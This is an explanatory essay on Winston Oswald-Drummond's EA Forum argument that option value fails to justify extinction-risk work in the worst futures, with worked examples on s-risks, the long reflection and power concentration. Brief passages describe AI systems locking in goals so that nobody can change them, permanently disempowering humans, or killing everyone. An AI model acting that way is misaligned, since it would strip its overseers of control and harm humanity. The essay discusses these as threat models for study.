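# Winston Oswald-Drummond's case for prioritizing suffering reduction within longtermism

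## The argument and the ideas behind it

In a short post from October 2023, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Winston Oswald-Drummond argued that people who want the far future to go well should put some effort now into preventing the worst outcomes. The post appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Some of them hold that humanity should survive first and judge later whether carrying on was a good idea. Oswald-Drummond thinks this plan fails in the futures that ought to worry us, because later generations can't be counted on to call a halt if things go terribly.

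Little about the author is public. The post was made from an account named “Winston”, and the EA Forum Wiki’s *Option value* entry dates it to 24 October 2023. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, gives the surname. An older version of the *Team* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity that works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, lists Oswald-Drummond as community manager, running an introductory fellowship, giving talks and hosting meetups. That version is probably from 2023 or 2024, judging by the research fellows on it. CLR’s primary ethical focus, according to its *About us* page, is reducing involuntary suffering. Before joining CLR, Oswald-Drummond did research, operations and community building at the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a smaller group with a similar aim. An undated profile on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, also places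 them at CLR. They are not listed on a newer version of CLR’s team page, which includes summer research fellows for 2026, or on CRS’s *Team* page, which mentions a book published in 2026. Their signed public writing on the subject seems to consist of this post and some forum comments, a few hundred words in total.

### Longtermism and its risks

Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* splits it into a moral claim and a practical one. The first is that future beings matter and may greatly outnumber everyone alive today, and the second is that people now can predictably benefit them. Critics mostly dispute the practical claim, arguing that the distant effects of any action may depend on things nobody can foresee.

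Longtermists distinguish three overlapping kinds of risk. Extinction risk is the risk that humanity, or all intelligent life originating on Earth, dies out. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of the future's potential value, such as a world dictatorship that never ends. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed so far. Such suffering would usually be an existential catastrophe too, but a very different one from extinction, which would leave no civilization from Earth to produce suffering on that scale.

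In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a civilization spread over many star systems might run its large computations on enormous numbers of digital minds. If those minds could suffer, and nobody in charge had a reason to care, the result would be an s-risk even if nobody wished harm on anyone. DiGiovanni grants that philosophers dispute whether a digital mind could suffer at all. The closest historical parallel is factory farming, which grew out of a demand for cheap meat rather than cruelty. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. A vengeful or sadistic ruler with very powerful technology could also cause other s-risks deliberately. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, which is relevant to Oswald-Drummond's request for only "some" resources.

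### Keeping the option open

Option value is the value of being able to put off a decision. The idea comes from finance, and environmental economists often apply it to irreversible choices. The EA Forum Wiki explains it with an example from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

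If the firm builds now, it earns $200 a year on average. That income is worth $2,200 in today's money, so the project nets $600. If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price has gone up. Half the time it builds and nets about $1,545 in today's money, and half the time it doesn't build and nets nothing, for an average of about $773. So the ability to wait is worth about $173 to the firm, even though it loses a year of sales by waiting.

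MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to “preserve option value” arguments*, describes a general argument, which they say they often hear and use themselves, that we should hold off on an irreversible step because we can still take it later. Human extinction is such a step. We do not know whether the future will hold more good than bad. If humanity survives, our descendants will know more than we do about ethics and about how things are turning out, and they can shut civilization down if that proves best. So even someone with serious doubts about the future has a reason to work against extinction today.

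This is a respectable argument, and it is stronger when the doubts are moral ones. DiGiovanni credits the philosopher William MacAskill with roughly the following version. Even if your best guess is that preventing s-risks matters most, you might work on survival for a while so that humanity can reflect at length and perhaps discover a more important priority it would otherwise have missed. You would lose only a little by your current views. In a 2018 essay that Oswald-Drummond quotes at length, Lukas Gloor reports that some people took this reasoning far enough to hold that a credence of 1 to 20% in “upside-focused” views, on which creating very good futures matters more in practice than preventing bad ones, would already make extinction risk a top priority.

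### Why the option fails

Oswald-Drummond’s reply turns on who would be making the later decision. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. To end a future that has gone badly, its inhabitants would need the ability to end it, an impartial concern for others that moved them to do so, and enough coordination to carry it through.
2. The futures with the most suffering very probably lack these things.
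3. Humanity’s survival therefore does not secure the option of stopping in the futures where stopping would matter most.
4. Some effort must therefore go into preventing those futures beforehand.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Oswald-Drummond supports it with a question about whether the inhabitants of such worlds would have the capacity to reflect and coordinate: “If they did, why would these worlds be so dystopian?” The reasoning starts from the outcome. Houses with working sprinklers seldom burn to the ground, so a burnt-out house probably had none, however common sprinklers are in the town. Similarly, a society able to examine itself and change course would probably have done so long before it filled the galaxy with suffering.

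The widget factory example shows how much this reduces the value of waiting. If a new manager takes over whenever the price falls and builds the factory regardless, waiting nets the firm about $545 on average, less than the $600 from building at once. Waiting was valuable only because the firm could decide not to build if the price fell, and the new manager builds anyway.

For each possible future that is worse than no future at all, let p be its probability, B how bad it is, and s the chance that its inhabitants stop it in time. The option to stop is worth the sum of p × s × B over all these futures. People who rely on option value tend to imagine that s is fairly high in all of them, whereas on Oswald-Drummond's account s shrinks as B grows. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two equally likely bad futures. The first has a badness of 1 and a 90% chance that people stop it, while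 the second has a badness of 1,000 and a 1% chance. The average chance of stopping is nearly a half, but the option removes only about 1% of the expected harm because almost all of that harm is in the second future.

Oswald-Drummond offers no figures of their own. They call step 2 "very unlikely", which is a judgement about what terrible societies are like. In a more pessimistic footnote, they doubt that humans or their successors would reflect carefully and coordinate on the best course even in futures that go fairly well, but they call this more open to discussion and do not rest the argument on it.

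The move from step 3 to step 4 is less secure than it looks because it depends on two further claims. The first is that preventing extinction is not enough to prevent s-risks. Oswald-Drummond says this explicitly, on the grounds that a world that survives may still be heading for an s-risk. The second is that people today can change the odds of an s-risk, and the post gives no argument for this.

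DiGiovanni tries to explain how people today could reduce s-risks in the distant future. The world may soon enter a state that lasts for a very long time, for instance because a powerful AI system has fixed its goals in place and can stop anyone from changing them. If some of these lasting states are more prone to s-risks than others, people now need only foresee what pushes the world toward one kind or the other, which is much closer in time than events a million years away. DiGiovanni admits that telling the dangerous states from the safer ones might be very hard. A second approach is to leave future people better placed to prevent s-risks themselves, for example by spreading a norm against gambling with immense suffering. This is compatible with Oswald-Drummond's position, because they object only to relying on future people “by default”, and somebody who spends money now on better norms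 isn't doing that.

Oswald-Drummond concludes, “Some resources should go toward preventing worst-case outcomes in advance.” A reader might infer that extinction would protect against futures that are worse than nothing and that nobody will be able to stop. Oswald-Drummond rejects this inference, writing that “the takeaway is not that we should consider increasing extinction risk” and that some effort should go instead toward “increasing the quality of the future conditional on humanity surviving”. This is consistent with the argument, because steps 1 to 3 remove only one reason for working against extinction and include no estimate of whether the future will be good or bad on balance.

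The post's target is also narrower than its title suggests. Oswald-Drummond had only the case for preventing extinction in mind, but a commenter worried that readers would conclude that keeping options open is a mistake in general. The post originally referred to existential risk, and Oswald-Drummond agreed to change this to extinction risk after another reader objected. Oswald-Drummond had used the broader term to cover a variant of the argument, which holds that if we avoid the lesser kinds of value lock-in in the near future (states in which one set of values controls the future and can hardly be changed), later people can coordinate against s-risks. They conceded that this might be a strange argument to make.

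### What the reply assumes about ethics

Two moral premises are enough for steps 1 to 3: future suffering counts, and some possible futures are worse than no future. A person who rejects the second premise, and thinks any future with people in it is better than an empty one, would never want to use the option of stopping. The option value argument therefore gives that person no reason that Oswald-Drummond's reply could undermine.

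Both of Oswald-Drummond's former employers are known for a more demanding outlook than the post's, and readers may easily read that outlook into it. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding add that the concern is usually with severe suffering rather than mere discomfort. On some of these views, suffering weighs more than happiness, so an act that adds to suffering must produce a much larger amount of good to make up for it. On stricter views, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. DiGiovanni also describes a view about creating new lives, on which it is bad to create a miserable being and at best neutral to create a happy one.

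Oswald-Drummond's reply does not depend on any of this. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, also thinks that a galaxy with vastly more misery than joy would be worse than an empty one, and can accept all four steps. That utilitarian may disagree with CLR or CRS about how much to spend. As DiGiovanni says, on such a view securing a wonderful future can come before reducing s-risks if the s-risks are improbable enough. Oswald-Drummond leaves the amount open. The post begins with a reader who is unsure whether the future will be good on balance, and it does not require that reader to stop valuing happiness.

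### Earlier versions of the point

More than half of the post consists of quotations, which Oswald-Drummond presents as fuller explanations of the same point. The oldest quotation that closely matches the post's title is from Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who wrote that option value “doesn’t help in the cases where it is most needed”. They asked whether future agents could decide against colonizing space. They argued that agents with good enough values to hold back for moral reasons would probably have colonized space in a fairly decent way anyway, and that most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than we would. Their support carries extra weight because they favour work against extinction on other grounds, in an essay titled *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*.

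Gloor objects that if moral philosophy is left to future generations, people will act on a downside-focused view (one on which preventing bad futures matters more in practice than creating very good ones) only in a future run by careful and compassionate thinkers, where it is least needed. Gloor thinks most of the danger lies in passing a point of no return by accident, but grants that option value, properly understood, raises the importance of extinction risk "quite a bit". Oswald-Drummond quotes this concession but does not repeat it in the paragraphs around the quotation. DiGiovanni describes two ways humanity could lose control. Settlers might spread to the stars before humanity has finished reflecting, and then be too far apart to coordinate, or AI systems might permanently disempower humans. A commenter said they had made the same point in a 2019 master's thesis, using similar sources.

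The central idea was not new in 2023, and Oswald-Drummond acknowledged this. They also thanked Gloor and David Althaus, whose 2016 definition of s-risks DiGiovanni uses, for comments. Their own contribution is mostly framing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz were asking about space colonization, and Gloor was writing for people drawn to downside-focused views. Oswald-Drummond asks the plainer question of whether a civilization in terrible shape would ever shut itself down, and says it would need ability and coordination as well as good values. Their conclusion is modest enough to be accepted by people who disagree about nearly everything else in ethics.

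## Which futures could still be stopped

Oswald-Drummond's central claim is that people are least able to stop a future when it most needs stopping. Comparing three possible futures makes this easier to judge. In a good future, people reflect on how things are going and act on what they learn. In a moderately bad one, people can still notice what has gone wrong and stop it. In a very bad one, indifferent or malicious agents are in control, and nobody who cares about the suffering has the power to end it.

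The numbers in this table are invented and are conditional on humanity surviving. Extinction counts as 0. A future that people stop also counts as 0, which ignores any suffering before they stop it.

| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution if no future can stop | If only the moderately bad one can | If every bad one can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | +100 | +70 | +70 | +70 |
| Moderately bad | 10% | −50 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
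| Very bad | 20% | −400 | −80 | −80 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | −15 | −10 | +70 |

Someone who trusts later generations to end any bad future would value that option at 85, the difference between −15 and +70. If Oswald-Drummond is right that only the moderately bad future can be stopped, the option is worth 5.

With everything else held fixed, those 5 points change whether survival beats extinction only if the value of the very bad future falls in the narrow band between −350 and −325. If that future is milder, survival comes out ahead even when nobody can ever stop anything. If it is worse, survival comes out behind even with the usable option.

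The table is illustrative, and its 20% chance of the very bad future is probably far too high. Gloor thinks extremely good outcomes are much more likely than extremely bad ones, because a civilization would aim for the good ones, whereas the worst require things to go wrong in very specific ways. But the option's value stays the same if the very bad future is less likely and proportionally worse. If its probability falls from 20% to 2%, the other 18% goes to futures worth about nothing, and the very bad future is ten times worse, then that future still contributes −80 and the usable option is still worth 5.

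### Stopping, steering and honest mistakes

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from commenter Siebe Rozendal's 2019 master's thesis, explains why the usable share is so small. Rozendal sorts future societies by whether they could change course and whether they would want to if their prospects looked bad. Only societies that meet both conditions have any option value, and they would seldom need to use it.

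Rozendal allows that a wise and powerful society might still have good reason to think extinction the better course, but it would also have to be unable to improve its prospects in any other way. This condition is demanding because people who can shut a civilization down can usually reform it. Suppose the people of the moderately bad future turn it into a good one instead of ending it. Their 10% then contributes +10, rather than the 0 it would contribute if they ended it. The expected value of survival rises from −15 to 0, so the power to reform adds 15 points, three times as much as the power to stop.

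Some defenders of option value had this wider power in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2013 statement of the argument Rozendal quotes and criticises, wrote of preserving our ability "to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". MacAskill also thought that a much smaller population was a more realistic use of the option than extinction. Oswald-Drummond's post is about shutting everything down, so it understates what a decent society could do with more time, but not what could be done in the very bad future, where the people who would want reform have no more power to achieve it than to shut everything down.

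Rozendal worries that a small, ambitious group might use a power to end civilization in a future that was going very well. In the example, the 5 points disappear if this happens in one of every fourteen good futures.

A harder problem for Oswald-Drummond is that a terrible future might be a mistake. They ask why a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants could reflect and coordinate. One possible answer is that the inhabitants don't know it is dystopian. A kind and well-organised civilization might run vast numbers of digital minds, sincerely believing that they feel nothing. If it later discovered that they were suffering, it would have the ability and the motive to stop. If a quarter of the very bad futures are like this, the option to stop gains another 20 points, and the expected value of survival rises from −10 to +10. If only one in eight are, the expected value is 0.

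The argument depends a good deal on how much of the worst suffering would come from ignorance rather than indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of it would come from indifferent or malicious agents, which supports Oswald-Drummond's case. Factory farming also supports it, because the practice has continued long after people had good evidence that the animals suffer. A correction can also come too late, since a civilization could pass Gloor's point of no return even with the best intentions. Still, none of this shows that the share of correctable mistakes is below an eighth, and the post does not discuss such mistakes.

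### Powerful AI and the distribution of power

Advanced AI is the usual candidate for an indifferent ruler. In forum comments outside the post's own thread, Oswald-Drummond argued that intelligent agents could have almost any values, citing the orthogonality thesis that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently. An AI could know that its values lacked nuance and went against human ones, "and just not care". Oswald-Drummond thinks this holds even if there are objective moral truths, since an AI could discover them and be unmoved. If so, the AI's greater intelligence would not help people in the very bad future.

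They were less sure that AI would lead to value lock-in. Powerful AIs "may be widely distributed", they wrote, so that no single system takes over everything. They also pointed out that an AI with humane values could still lock those values in, and they doubted that anyone could give AIs values that everyone would be happy with.

Forecasts differ on how widely power will be spread. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) disputes the common picture in which one company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and a few people control it. *All Watched Over* (2026) is more pessimistic. Bigger systems cost more, so the few parties able to afford them might capture all the economic value, and concentrated power could become the "default path", though not an inevitable one.

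Keeping power spread out may not preserve the option of stopping a bad future. If each future ruler independently has an even chance of being decent, a single ruler gives a 50% chance that a bad future can be stopped. With ten rulers, the chance that all of them are indifferent is only 1 in 1,024, so at least one decent ruler almost certainly keeps some power. But the chance that all ten are decent is also 1 in 1,024, so if stopping a bad future needs everyone's consent, spreading power out makes it nearly impossible.

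Whether dividing power helps therefore depends largely on what needs stopping. If each ruler can end the suffering on their own territory, about half of it ends on average whether power is concentrated or divided, and dividing power mainly makes the extreme outcomes rarer. Decent rulers might also bargain with the others. Dividing power is riskier if one reckless party can do enormous damage everywhere. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* warns that the more people control AI that can invent new weapons or take over, the more likely it is that someone vicious will use it. Preventing that might require surveillance of everyone, which would concentrate power again.

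A parallel dispute concerns whether Western countries should merge their AGI work into one project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organisation Forethought leans against a merger because of the risks of concentrated power, but calls its view very uncertain. The same uncertainty seems right for lock-in. Oswald-Drummond's doubt about lock-in is reasonable, but if nobody controls the world, there may also be nobody who can stop the course it is on.

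*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* argues that whoever holds supreme power can sincerely believe that keeping it preserves option value, since giving power away is hard to undo. But concentrated power leaves everyone else with fewer options, because it makes the world more likely to commit to one vision of the future without much shared reflection.

### Reflective people with bad values

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, raised the same issue in a comment on Oswald-Drummond's post. He wrote that the option value argument works best when "I specifically am the one whose options ...". Humanity is a different agent, he argued, and might choose something awful even after careful reflection. It might endorse harsh retribution, punish outsiders and heretics, or accept enormous s-risks for the sake of enormous gains. He compared this to machines whose goal is to fill the universe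 with paperclips, and which pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

This goes further than Oswald-Drummond's post, in which the worst futures lack reflection or compassion. Tomasik fears that reflection could lead people to approve of the suffering. But some of his cases are moral disagreements. Gloor describes a future in which 99% of an astronomically large population thrives and 1% suffers greatly. That future involves an s-risk, and Tomasik would presumably hate it, but someone with an upside-focused view might call it a success and think that a society that knowingly chose it had used its options well. Retribution is a more damaging case, because a classical utilitarian has as much reason as Tomasik to object to pointless punishment.

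One survey offers some evidence of how common such values are. It seemed to show that a quarter of people in China believe at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal, unbearable pain, with similar results in three other countries. Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems raised by AI, found this so extreme that they suspected mixed-up results or careless answers, so the survey is weak support for Tomasik. But Dai has a related doubt. They think most people lack both the cognitive capacity and a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way, and that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better.

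Magnus Vinding, who also writes on reducing suffering, argued more broadly in the thread that option value brings "option disvalue" with it, such as the option of losing control and causing a worst-case future. This is a fair warning against treating survival as if it only added choices. But the table already includes the very bad future at −80, so a separate deduction for the chance of ending up there would count it twice.

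### Doubts about a long reflection

The hope that our descendants will decide wisely often rests on a long reflection, a period in which a secure humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes a summary of proposed lengths, which range from Toby Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps… a million years".

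Hanson doubts that anyone could keep the world from changing for that long. People make many small, correlated choices, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. According to extracts in the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, preventing this for centuries would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic does.

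Vinding made a similar case under Oswald-Drummond's post by quoting their own essay, *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* (2022). It says that the belief that we can choose to create a long reflection may be an "illusion of control", because civilization tends to follow its immediate interests. A long reflection would also need strong limits on what people may do, and it might end without agreement or be hijacked by malevolent people. The need for strong limits and the risk of hijacking make each other worse, since a system strong enough to stop everyone from acting early would be valuable to hijack.

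Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that it would be difficult to eliminate existential risks and s-risks before making any consequential decisions, as the long reflection requires. Stocker also asks whether people could sustain the process for 10,000 years without harming themselves or the environment, and whether moral philosophy makes progress when isolated from the situations it is about.

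These criticisms weaken the million-year version much more than the option value argument itself. People in the moderately bad future need only notice that something is terrible and agree to end it. They do not have to settle ethics first, just as countries abolished slavery without first agreeing on a theory of morality. The critics do undermine the idea that a wise collective decision will happen by itself once humanity is safe. Vinding concludes that there is no substitute for reflecting now, partly because resources spent pursuing an unlikely long reflection cannot go to more urgent work, such as steering away from worst-case outcomes.

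Oswald-Drummond's pessimistic footnote about futures that go fairly well leads to the same conclusion. If people in the moderately bad future stopped it only one time in five, the usable option in the example would shrink from 5 points to 1. MacAskill is much more hopeful about preserving options but, in a passage Dai quotes, estimates the expected value of the future, given survival, at only 5–10% of what it might be. This estimate supports the footnote but doesn't show that the future will be bad, because a future that falls that far short could still be good on the whole. Oswald-Drummond is right that their argument doesn't need the footnote, because the very bad future would remain even if people always stopped the moderately bad one.

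### What remains of option value

Gloor's criticism of option value takes up much of Oswald-Drummond's post, but Gloor also gives three reasons why some option value remains. The first is that some downside risks would remain even after a long reflection, if one happened, and careful and compassionate people who were still around could reduce them.

Gloor's second reason is that our descendants will know more, and what they learn could change which risks look worst. The discoveries might come from infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in a universe that may contain infinite amounts of good and bad, or from anthropics, the study of what we can infer from our existence as observers. Gloor currently thinks humanity is more likely to cause astronomical suffering than to fail to prevent it somewhere else, partly because the observable universe looks empty. If that turned out to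 be wrong, even someone who cares only about suffering would have a strong reason to want a compassionate civilization to survive.

The third reason is that if many people adopt an upside-focused view after long reflection, they will probably also try to build the sort of future that view values. So someone who is unsure about upside-focused views today should expect the future to be better, by the standards of those views, in the cases where people end up accepting them. An average over all possible futures would miss this correlation.

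All three reasons apply mainly where thoughtful people are in control, so they raise the value of the better futures without making the very bad one easier to stop. This increase can still matter a great deal. In the example, if only the moderately bad future can stop, raising the value of the good future from 100 to 115 brings the total just above zero, which the 5 points alone could not do. This fits Gloor's view that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, but not overwhelmingly so. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* reproduces all three reasons, but Oswald-Drummond does not discuss them.

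The commenter Dai objected to that title and preferred something like "The option value argument for preventing extinction doesn't work", but the title stayed the same. Besides the risk that readers might take the post as a case against keeping options open, Dai expected people to start using "the option value argument" to mean only the argument about extinction, and linked to an example of someone doing so. The complaint is sensible, because the idea applies to irreversible decisions in general, and economists were developing versions of it for that purpose in the 1970s, according to the EA Forum post *Option Value: An Introductory Guide*. Spreading power widely and delaying space settlement also keep options open, and Oswald-Drummond's reasoning doesn't count against either.

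The only objection Oswald-Drummond answered in the thread was about the draft's use of "existential risk". The commenter argued that extinction and undesirable lock-ins don't belong in one category, because preventing extinction is bad if the future will be worse than nothing, whereas preventing undesirable lock-ins seems good however the future is likely to go. Oswald-Drummond disputed the claim about lock-ins, because a bad lock-in might still prevent something worse. In the example, a lock-in that fixed the world at −50 would be a disaster if the world were otherwise heading for the good future, but far better than continuing towards −400.

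## Reducing extinction risk compared with improving the surviving future

If Oswald-Drummond is right, people who prioritize preventing extinction need a better reason than the hope that later generations will prevent a bad future. A fairly strong reason is that the future will probably be good and could be enormous, and extinction would end it forever.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that future beings could be so numerous that a small change in the chance that they exist can matter more than a large benefit to people now. Extinction is also permanent, whereas later events will overwhelm the effects of most of what people do today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that reducing extinction risk is urgent and can have an unusually large effect for the effort involved. We know of specific dangers this century and have reasonable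 ideas for reducing them, and preventing one event seems easier than steering a civilization for millions of years.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect our descendants to pursue mostly good outcomes. Future agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, care about things that leave us indifferent, or value the very things we consider harmful. They think the last is very unlikely because there are so many other things to want. They conclude that if future agents deliberately create minds with extreme feelings, far more of those minds will probably be happy than miserable.

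The argument from size depends on moral assumptions. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion that Toby Tremlett hosted on the EA Forum, the researcher Michael St Jules denied that creating happy people makes things better for their own sake. On that view, extinction harms only the billions of people it kills. If humanity survives, astronomical numbers of beings could have good or bad lives, so St Jules would rather work on improving those lives.

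MacAskill doubts that value keeps growing in proportion to population. If it did, a guaranteed happy civilization within the solar system would have half the expected value of a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a civilization 20 times as large. He finds it hard to accept that the gamble is better, but still thinks far more is at stake in the future than in the present century.

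### A good future without much option value

Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree with Oswald-Drummond that option value is small. When they modelled a future whose value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option of not colonizing space was worth only 0.07. Even so, they concluded in 2018 that reducing extinction risk is positive on most of the moral views they considered.

Both claims can hold because option value is only part of the value of survival. In the example from the previous section, suppose the very bad future has a probability of 1% instead of 20%, and the good future is 19 percentage points more likely. Survival is then worth 80 if people can never stop a bad future, and 85 if they can stop the moderately bad one. Someone could therefore give the option no value and still have a strong reason to want humanity to survive.

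Brauner and Grosse-Holz are less confident than those figures imply. When they extrapolated from the humans and animals alive today, they got a positive value for the future if they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but a negative one if they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more influence on the total. They find their argument about what future agents will want more persuasive, but even then they consider space colonization positive on only a majority, and not an overwhelming one, of welfare-based views.

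Several other considerations raise their estimate, especially for pessimists. If humanity dies out, aliens or a later species with values further from ours might colonize the same region of space. The universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. Efforts to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic also prevent lesser catastrophes that humanity would survive but that might leave it with worse values and less cooperation. They roughly estimate that this adds a long-term benefit half as large as that of preventing extinction. They leave AI out of this last point because a misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to set civilization back.

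Their practical advice is close to Oswald-Drummond's. They want longtermists to fund several kinds of work, including some not mainly aimed at preventing extinction, and they think people who give very high priority to avoiding harm would probably prefer work of that kind.

### DiGiovanni's objections

DiGiovanni disputes nearly every step of this estimate in *A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”*, starting with the ethics. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add up lives, counting each happy one as a gain and each miserable one as a loss. This leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. However wonderful a world without suffering is, some other world where huge numbers of people live in agony counts as better, provided it also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living.

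DiGiovanni prefers views on which no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. On those views, a vast future is probably bad even if most of its inhabitants thrive. But DiGiovanni grants that reducing extinction risk looks positive on utilitarian views that weigh happiness and suffering about equally. DiGiovanni also grants that every theory of population ethics has implications that are hard to accept. This objection therefore persuades only people who find the views it starts from attractive, and Oswald-Drummond's argument doesn't depend on it.

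The next disagreement is over our descendants' values. DiGiovanni accepts that they will probably know more and reason better than we do, but being better judges than us doesn't ensure that the future will be good on balance. Evolution and culture both favour beings who think life is worth spreading, because those who doubt it leave fewer descendants. A civilization could keep this bias even after long reflection. The worry is reasonable, but it counts against the future only if spreading life is a mistake, and most longtermists would not agree that it is.

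DiGiovanni has a better argument against the idea that people who try to do good will produce more good than harm. Many longtermists think a really good world needs many things at once, such as happiness, knowledge and beauty. Suffering seems much simpler. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of intense but mindless pleasure, which would not be very good, with a world of intense physical pain, which would be terrible. If that is right, many things have to go well for a future to be excellent, while one failure can make it awful. Readers who give suffering no special priority can accept this argument, so it fits Oswald-Drummond's case. DiGiovanni admits that a few ideal futures might still be good enough to outweigh the bad ones.

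The point about aliens and later species depends on two unknown numbers. Let p be the chance that others colonize space if humanity dies out, and let x be how many times worse their colonization would be than ours. Someone who thinks human colonization is bad should see it as the lesser evil only if p × x is greater than 1. If p is one half, their colonization would have to be more than twice as bad as ours. DiGiovanni thinks this test slightly favors the case for survival, because the others would probably start millions of years later and reach less of space. Any value of x is a guess, because humanity is the only known case.

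The estimate for relieving existing suffering is just as fragile. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on goals we would endorse as on goals directly opposed to them. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10, and that change alone makes the expected harm from survival exceed the suffering it relieves. There is little evidence for either ratio, so the calculation gives little support to either side.

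DiGiovanni largely accepts that work to prevent extinction can also make the world more cooperative and prevent smaller catastrophes. But someone who mainly wants those benefits should usually pursue them directly, since the most efficient way to prevent extinction is unlikely to be the most efficient way to get them.

### Aiming at good outcomes

The best reply to DiGiovanni is probably Gloor's point that a civilization would aim for very good outcomes. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues set out to criticise Brauner and Grosse-Holz, but one member of the team came to agree with their conclusion. That member argued that the most extreme futures dominate the expected value. A very powerful AI designed to create value could produce astronomically more of it than a world where nobody was trying to create it. An AI designed to create suffering could do comparable harm, but it is much harder to imagine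 why anyone would build one.

Factory farming shows that people can cause enormous suffering without aiming to. Intentions still matter, though, because a deliberate effort would probably cause more suffering with the same resources. In the version of the example where 89% of surviving futures are good and 1% are very bad, survival would lose its value only if the very bad future were worth −8,900, or 89 times as bad as the good one is good. This is close to the threshold Gloor gave in a comment on the 2018 essay. Gloor guessed that preventing bad futures becomes the better aim only for someone who weighs extreme suffering about 100 times as heavily as extreme happiness, but advised a lot of caution about the number.

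Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in Tremlett's symposium, gives s-risks low priority because he thinks suffering will probably be a very small part of what our descendants do with their energy. He was less sure about the extremes, saying that maximising pleasure feels “meh” while maximising suffering sounds “pretty awful”. A favourable ratio of good futures to bad ones won't be enough to reassure people who share that reaction.

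### Dividing the next unit of effort

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* argues that reducing extinction risk should be the top priority only if the expected value of human survival and expansion is highly positive. If that value is only slightly positive, reducing extinction risk would be worth doing, but other work could easily be better.

The table uses invented figures to show how large the difference can be. It compares cutting extinction risk by one percentage point with moving one percentage point of surviving futures from very bad to good. It assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that people can stop only the moderately bad future.

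| Surviving futures | Value of survival | Cutting extinction risk by one point | Moving one point from very bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% very bad, valued at −400 | −10 | −0.1 | +4.0 |
| 20% very bad, valued at −300 | +10 | +0.1 | +3.2 |
| 1% very bad, valued at −400, and 89% good | +85 | +0.85 | +4.0 |

The value of reducing extinction risk depends on whether survival is good on average, and in the first two rows a modest disagreement about the very bad future changes whether that value is positive or negative. The value of improving the surviving future depends on the gap between good and very bad futures, which is large in every row, so people who disagree about whether the future will be good can still agree that preventing its worst forms is worthwhile.

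But reducing one risk by a percentage point may cost far more than reducing the other by a point. In the last row, extinction work does more good for the money if cutting extinction risk by a point costs less than about a fifth as much as cutting the risk of a very bad future by a point. That could easily be true, because cutting the risk of a very bad future by a point in that row would eliminate it, whereas extinction risk would fall only from 20% to 19%. If the same budget could halve either risk, halving extinction risk would add 8.5 and halving the risk of a very bad future would add 2.0. The choice therefore depends heavily on what additional money or work would achieve, which Oswald-Drummond's post doesn't estimate.

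### The 2025 debate week

The EA Forum debated this question during its Existential Choices Debate Week, from 17 to 23 March 2025. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked users whether, "on the margin", it was better to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" meant for the next talented person or funder with no prior preference. Users answered by placing their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Best of* shows the final vote as an image, with no figures in the text.

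The announcement linked to Oswald-Drummond's post as an example of a "disagree" vote. Tremlett changed the label to "disagree" after a reader pointed out that the post seemed to be on that side. Even the corrected label claims more than the post does, because someone who wants "some resources" for preventing the worst futures could think that such work already has enough and give their next donation to reducing extinction risk.

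Many supporters of work on extinction risk doubted that anyone knew how to improve the distant future. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), the commenter Buck thought that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but "much less tractable". Nick Laing expected work aimed at the future to lose almost all its effect within 20 years, and asked for an example of such work from 20 years ago that still mattered. Tremlett shared these doubts and also thought that visions of the future that seemed morally fine a century ago would probably look bad now, so ensuring that there is a future seemed safer than shaping it. That is a good reason to be wary of building a particular utopia, but a weaker objection to preventing astronomical suffering, which hardly any moral view would welcome.

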